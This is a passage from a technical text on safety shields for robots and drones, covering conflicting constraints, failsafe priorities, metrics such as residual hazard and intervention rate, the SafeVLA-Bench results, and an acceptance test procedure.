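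周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that China's industry ministry is seeking comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. Until these standards are finished, the maker of a legged robot has to choose a fallback action and justify it in its own risk assessment.

### When two constraints cannot both hold

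Suppose a robot in a narrow aisle has 0.6 m of free space to divide between a person on its left and a rack on its right. One constraint requires 0.5 m from the person and another requires 0.3 m from the rack. The robot can satisfy either constraint by moving over, but satisfying both would take 0.8 m. Stronger motors would not resolve this conflict, although they could help a robot that can't brake as hard as its barrier function requires.

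Under a *fixed priority order*, the robot satisfies the most important constraint first, then satisfies the next one as far as it still can. If people come first, for example, it keeps 0.5 m from a person and the remaining 0.1 m from a rack.

The alternative is to relax the constraints and penalise each violation. If s₁ is the shortfall in the distance to the person and s₂ the shortfall in the distance to the rack, the shield solves

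minimise w₁·s₁² + w₂·s₂² subject to s₁ + s₂ = 0.2 m

With equal weights, each clearance shrinks by 0.1 m, so the robot moves closer to a person to spare a rack. If the person's weight is 100 times the rack's, the person's clearance shrinks by only 2 mm. The weights therefore decide how the risk is split between the person and the rack. An optimiser can also make one constraint strict and relax only the less serious one, which here gives the same result as the priority order. The designer still has to choose the right constraint to relax. The order in Zhang and colleagues' Franka controller is unsuitable near people because it relaxes the distance to obstacles but not the joint limits.

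### A low battery and a person on the landing pad

Constraints that change over time are harder to rank. The example drone from the battery calculations flies at 10 m/s and needs 60 s to land. Suppose it is hovering 20 m above its pad with 100 s of flight time left when somebody walks onto the pad. One constraint requires the drone to stay at least 5 m from people, and the other requires it to land before the battery is empty. A second landing place is 300 m away.

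| Flight time left | What the drone can still do |
|---|---|
| 100 s | Wait, or fly to the second landing place |
| 90 s | Last chance to leave for the second landing place |
| 60 s | Last chance to start a normal landing on the pad |
| 0 s | Nothing, because it falls |

A simple fixed order that puts people first gives the worst result when a drone runs low on battery above a person. At a height of 20 m the drone is not within 5 m of anybody, so hovering satisfies the top constraint until the battery runs out and the drone falls on the person at about 20 m/s. Putting the battery first is hardly better, because the drone descends onto the person with its propellers turning.

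The priority order is fine, but the constraint tests only the drone's current distance from people. It should test whether the drone can still avoid hitting someone later, so that it keeps the drone within the viable states and not just outside the failure set. If the shield includes remaining energy in that test, waiting above an occupied pad becomes unsafe when 90 s of flight time are left, and the drone has to leave to satisfy the constraint that protects people.

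PX4 ranks actions instead of constraints. From mildest to most severe, its options are no action, warning, holding, returning, landing, disarming and flight termination. If several failsafes trigger together, PX4 takes the most severe action. In the guide's example, losing the pilot's controls triggers a return and losing the ground station link triggers a landing, so the drone lands if both are lost.

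This rule needs no information about the surroundings. Operators can work out the result from the list in advance or try combinations in a simulator PX4 provides. But severity here means how drastically an action ends the flight, which may have little to do with how much harm it causes. The guide describes no failsafe for a person on the landing pad. If somebody added one that holds the drone in place, an emergency battery level that triggers a landing would override it and bring the drone down on the pad.

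Relaxing the less serious constraint works better, provided the list includes constraints that can be broken without putting anyone at risk. The drone probably also has to land only on a pad and keep an energy reserve, and both of these rules can be relaxed first. If there is clear grass 6 m from the person, the drone can land there and break only the pad rule. Landing there requires a camera, software that recognises clear ground, and enough energy to reach it, so the shield has to start searching early.

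A sensible design for this drone would strictly enforce the constraint that protects people, check it ahead of time, and set the order in which the other constraints may be relaxed. It would also prevent most of these conflicts with a higher battery floor. Until a camera has confirmed that the pad is clear, the drone should keep enough energy to reach the second landing place, which means 90 s of flight plus the reserve. If someone walks onto the pad after the drone has committed to landing there, the reserve allows a short wait or a landing on the grass.

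## Measuring what an envelope prevents and what it costs

After choosing margins, fallbacks and priorities, a designer has to measure how much harm the envelope prevents and how much it reduces the work the machine gets done. Evaluations of shields mostly use six measures, and each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it counts | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Runs that complete the task | It ignores harm along the way |
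| Residual hazard | Runs in which the harm still occurs with the shield on | A robot that never moves gets a perfect score |
| Intervention rate | Control steps at which the shield rejects the proposed action | It mixes necessary rejections with needless ones |
| Safe success | Runs that complete the task without a violation | A harmless timeout and a crash count as the same failure |
| Cycle time | Time per completed task | It often leaves out runs that never finish |
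| Severity | The depth of the worst violation in a run | It depends on the scale somebody chose |

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. An episode ended only when the gripper reached its target or ran out of time, so it could count as a task success even if the arm hit a pillar. With pillars of 3 cm radius, as in training, the arm cleared them by about 1 cm. With pillars of 5.5 cm radius, it reached the target without a collision in fewer than 10% of episodes. After Hao added a training penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar, this collision-free success rate stayed above 88% at every size tested. The arm's path also became about 19% longer, which neither the task success rate nor the collision-free rate measures.

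Ranking filters by residual hazard alone, by contrast, can favour one that stops the robot too often. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares learned filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block. One filter cut wall contacts from 37% of episodes to none and block contacts from 11% to 1%, but it stopped the ball so often that the ball reached only 32% of the reachable goals, down from 72%. Another filter left wall contacts at 6% and block contacts at 1%, and the ball still reached 72% of the goals.

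A shield can intervene often without being cautious. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five cruise-control filters in 2,400 simulated episodes each. A standard barrier filter changed 8.1% of actions and kept the required gap to the car in front throughout 74% of episodes. A filter that adjusted its margin to recent prediction errors changed only 6.6% of actions but kept the gap throughout 94% of episodes. None of the five filters allowed a collision, so they would all have scored the same on a collision count.

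The rate also counts a slight correction the same as full braking. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a barrier filter that accounts for the effort of its future corrections. Over 100 collision-avoidance cases, its average intervention effort was roughly half that of a conventional barrier filter.

Suppose a successful pick takes 20 s and a failed one times out after 60 s. If 90% of runs succeed, the robot needs 26.7 s for each completed pick. If a stricter shield lowers success to 60%, it needs 60 s. The average cycle time of successful runs is 20 s in both cases, so safe completed tasks per hour is a better measure. It also includes the time lost to stops, which mattered so much in the two factory cells.

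### Why one setting is not enough

A designer can make almost any shield look safe by widening its margin, or productive by narrowing it. A comparison of two shields at one setting therefore partly reflects how cautiously their designers tuned them. Cao and colleagues would have ranked their battery predicates wrongly if they had tested only a 5 mm margin.

The maze study shows how much the setting matters. The researchers built three filters. One used the internal state of a world model. Another used a world model that had also trained on safety labels, and the last had a separate image encoder trained on those labels alone. They set each filter to accept at most a chosen share of hazardous actions, then counted the safe actions it refused:

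| Hazardous actions accepted, at most | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The filters perform almost identically at the loosest setting. At the strictest, the separate encoder refuses fewer than half as many safe actions as the others. Which row matters depends on the harm. The last row is irrelevant for actions near a person, because letting through one in five hazardous actions is unacceptable there.

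A fair comparison also requires tuning the simple alternative. When Zhou and colleagues chose a fixed margin using separate development data, it kept 162 of 180 test episodes safe, against 158 for the adaptive filter. Chance could explain the difference, but the test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

### What SafeVLA-Bench found

Benchmarks for vision-language-action models have mostly reported task success. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety scores to two of them without changing the tasks: LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen. They tested 18 models on the tabletop and nine in the kitchen, using these limits:

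| What the rule protects | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | Force between arm and furniture, between held object and furniture, and at any other recorded contact | 200 N |
| Other objects | Movement of an object the robot has no reason to move | 5 mm |
| The held object | Tilt during transport | 15° |
| The held object | Downward slip in the gripper | 2 cm |
| The robot | Torque at a joint | 87 N m |
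| The robot | Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

Each rule is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For the rule "the force always stays at or below 200 N", a run's score is 200 minus its highest force in newtons, so a peak of 150 N scores +50 and a peak of 260 N scores −60. A run is safe if its lowest score across all rules is at least zero. A shield combines its predicates by taking the same minimum.

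Some tasks require the robot to break a rule. For example, it can't slide a bottle into a wine rack without tilting the bottle. The benchmark therefore uses labels on each task to switch off the rules that don't apply. A rule stays off for the whole episode, even if only one part of the task conflicts with it, so the benchmark can miss a violation in another part.

Severity rises linearly from 0 at the limit to 1 at a second, "severe" level, and stays at 1 above that. For contact force, the limit is 200 N and the severe level is 400 N, so 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5 and 500 N scores 1. Any contact between parts of the arm scores 1. Each run gets the severity of its worst violation.

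On the tabletop, 15 models completed more than 90% of their runs, but each broke at least one rule in 18–28% of all runs. In the kitchen, each model broke a rule in 38–56% of its *successful* runs. The most successful kitchen model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its runs but ranked sixth of nine for safety. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes (12.3% of its runs), mainly because it seldom succeeded, and its average severity was the worst of the nine.

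Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful runs. An evaluation that checks safety only in successful runs would miss the violations in failed ones.

In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. Either the task can't be done within the limits, or all nine models share an avoidable fault. The benchmark results don't show which, so somebody has to watch the runs and decide whether to change the rule or the models.

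### How far the rates depend on the thresholds

Fan and colleagues scored the same runs again with different limits. The table gives the average share of successful runs that broke at least one rule:

| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Other objects may move 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
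| Held objects may tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All of these relaxed, with 176 N m of torque | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The violation rates depend heavily on the force limit. With every limit relaxed, violations almost disappear in the tabletop runs, but about a fifth of successful kitchen runs still break a rule. A force of 500 N is about the weight of a 51 kg object, so the kitchen result doesn't depend on an overly strict definition of contact.

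The 200 N limit is harder to defend. Fan and colleagues took it from ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force on people, but these simulations include no people. A force of 200 N would damage a wine glass but not a kitchen worktop. The limit therefore measures rough handling but is a poor measure of harm, which depends on the object.

The simulator adds uncertainty because brief contact forces depend partly on how it calculates collisions. On the tabletop, the typical force violation lasted one 50 ms control step. Counting only forces that lasted at least two steps lowered the unsafe share for the 15 most successful tabletop models to 10–22%, and the share of unsafe successes in the kitchen to 26–46%. In a small trial on a real arm, which checked only two kinds of rule, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

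SafeVLA-Bench describes its ranking of models as largely stable under moderate changes to the limits, with an average agreement of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. The average falls to 0.75 when comparisons in which the changed limit affected no model are excluded. Raising the force limit to 500 N changed which model ranked safest in all five groups of tasks, counting new ties as changes. The benchmark is strong evidence that task success hides rough handling, but a buyer shouldn't use its safety score to choose between two closely ranked models.

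### Whether safety has to cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not hold back learning or limit what the robot can achieve, although many engineers expect it to. The paper treats the shield as part of the robot's surroundings. The controller proposes an action, the shield passes or replaces it, and the controller receives the reward for what the robot actually did.

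The proof assumes the most permissive shield possible and rests on three observations.

1. The robot stays in viable states whatever the controller proposes, so training is safe from the start.
2. The shielded surroundings still follow fixed rules, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary surroundings converges here too.
3. The shield never changes the actions of a controller that is already safe, so every safe controller earns the same reward with the shield as without it. Any other controller becomes safe once it acts through the shield. The best shielded controller therefore earns as much as the best safe one.

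The comparison is with the best controller that *never* fails, so a robot that could earn more by taking risks, like the delivery drone that flew between buildings at a 3% risk of a crash, still gives up that extra reward. The proof also assumes that the robot starts in a viable state, that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and that the same shield is used in training and in use. It covers only the result at the end of learning, not how long learning takes.

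Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks. The car has more than 40 observed quantities, too many for an exact shield, so they trained approximations. One used model predictive shielding, with a learned fallback that had to bring the car to a known safe state such as standing still. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of two unshielded methods, and in the task that rewarded fast circling inside a wall, the car learned faster with the shield. However, the car is an easy case because it can always stop, and a drone has no equivalent safe state.

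Engineers usually add a shield after a vision-language-action model has finished training, which breaks one of the proof's conditions. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated arm had to put an onion in a bowl without disturbing the bottles around it. The arm succeeded in 81.3% of runs without a shield and in 1.3% with AEGIS, the shield that keeps the gripper away from an obstacle identified by a vision-language model. In one run, AEGIS corrected the arm continuously from step 40 to step 88. Each correction moved the gripper away from the onion as well as the bottles, and the run timed out.

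The shield prevented almost every success and removed very little harm. The benchmark's official cost score fell from 16.3 to 0.3 with the shield, but nearly all of that cost was already present in the starting scene. After Cui and colleagues subtracted it, the arm's own cost was 0.067 without the shield and zero with it.

Their remedy, FailBank, uses the shield as a teacher. The model controls the arm while the shield only records what it would have changed. The software keeps the useful corrections, adds successful actions that needed none, and retrains a small part of the model on both. The retrained model then runs without a shield. It put the onion in the bowl in 82.7% of runs. These are the averages over ten tasks for the main model:

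| Version | Task success | Cost caused by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0% | 47.8 |
| Original model with AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 |
| Retrained with FailBank, no shield | 74.5% | 30.8 |

FailBank again had the highest success with a second model, but its cost was 8.1, compared with 6.3 for AEGIS. The remaining cost matters because nothing checks the retrained model's actions. A designer could restore a shield, which should then have less to correct.

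*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) builds safety into training. A second network estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If it can, training improves only task performance; otherwise, training improves only safety. The finished model runs without a shield. In five simulated environments, it averaged 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA, an earlier method that penalises violations throughout training, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

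Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if it completes the task without violations, so their success rates can't be compared with FailBank's, which count any completed task. The best of their five results is 68%, so at least 32% of runs in every environment failed or broke a rule. This kind of training leaves less for a shield to prevent, but a shield is still needed.

The onion task is consistent with the proof. The unshielded arm usually succeeded with almost no safety violations, so safe routes to the onion existed and the shield blocked them. Before blaming the safety requirement for a large loss of performance, a designer should check whether the shield forbids safe actions and whether the controller has ever trained with it.

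### An acceptance procedure

An assessor should start with the stopping distance, because most of the envelope relies on it. It is measured from when an obstacle enters the scanner's field to when the robot stands still, with the heaviest permitted load on the worst permitted floor. Testing at two speeds separates the effect of delay from that of weak braking. Suppose the warehouse robot stops in 0.27 m from 0.6 m/s and in 0.78 m from 1.2 m/s. Dividing each distance by its speed gives 0.45 s and 0.65 s. By the stopping formula, these equal t + v/(2a), where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration, so a is 1.5 m/s² and t is 0.25 s. The deceleration matches what the designer assumed for a loaded robot, but the reaction time is 0.05 s too long.

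The assessor next searches for violations in simulation. Tests from random starting states find common problems, but a search program can find rarer ones by varying the load, floor grip, delays and people's movements to lower the minimum safety score. The assessor should also run the robot without its shield. If the hazard never occurs even then, as when the recycling arm carried its load safely above the terminals, a perfect result with the shield on doesn't show that the shield prevented anything.

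Estimating the violation rate still requires random runs. If n independent runs produce no violation, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the upper bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and 6% after 50. Runs chosen by a search program don't count towards n because they don't represent normal use.

The assessor then gives the shield false information: a frozen scan, a distance that reads 3 cm too long, a missing return, or a load reported as smaller than it is. The designer should write down the expected response to each fault before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the robot did.

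In service, the log should record near-misses as well as harm. If the margin at 1.2 m/s is 19.4 cm, an emergency stop that ends less than 10 cm from the shelf has used about half the margin or more. The log should also separate *false stops*, where the sensor was wrong (for example, dust registered as an obstacle), from stops that were correct but unwelcome. If somebody walked close to the robot and then turned away, the stop was correct, even though no collision would have followed. False stops need a better sensor or filter, while frequent correct stops need a different layout or protective field.

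Some changes invalidate earlier measurements:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Tool | Self-collision, contact area, the robot's mass in the contact formula |
| Payload | Stopping distance, joint braking, grip force, overhang |
| Software | Reaction time, sensor readings at known distances, responses to faults |
| Controller | Task success, residual hazard, intervention rate |
| Site | Floor grip, glass, cables, walking routes, the way to the charger |

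A learned filter's error limit applies only to hazards like those used to calibrate it, so it may not hold when the controller changes, even though a shield is supposed to work with any controller. In the maze study, the researchers calibrated their filters on random actions and acknowledge that the limit does not yet extend to the actions a planner proposes.

### Too loose, too tight or aimed at the wrong hazard

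An envelope is too loose if harm or near-misses occur while the sensors, brakes and surroundings all match the designer's assumptions. In these cases, the shield typically intervenes too late.

Long unbroken interventions that end in a timeout, as with the onion, suggest that the envelope is too tight. So does a large drop in success on a task where the unshielded robot rarely did harm.

An envelope aimed at the wrong hazard is harder to notice because its overall figures can be excellent. The maze filter based on the plain world model accepted 1.8% of hazardous actions, within its 2% target, but it accepted 15.3% of those involving the block because the model's internal state no longer tracked the block's position. The overall figure hid this failure because it included many wall hazards. An assessor should therefore ask for the residual hazard for each row of the hazard list, and treat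 any incident in which the shield did not intervene as a sign of a missing or misdirected predicate.

Varying the margin in simulation helps distinguish these faults. If widening it reduces the harm, the envelope was too loose. If narrowing it raises task success and leaves the harm unchanged, the envelope was too tight. If the intervention rate changes with the margin but the harm doesn't, the predicate is probably measuring the wrong quantity.
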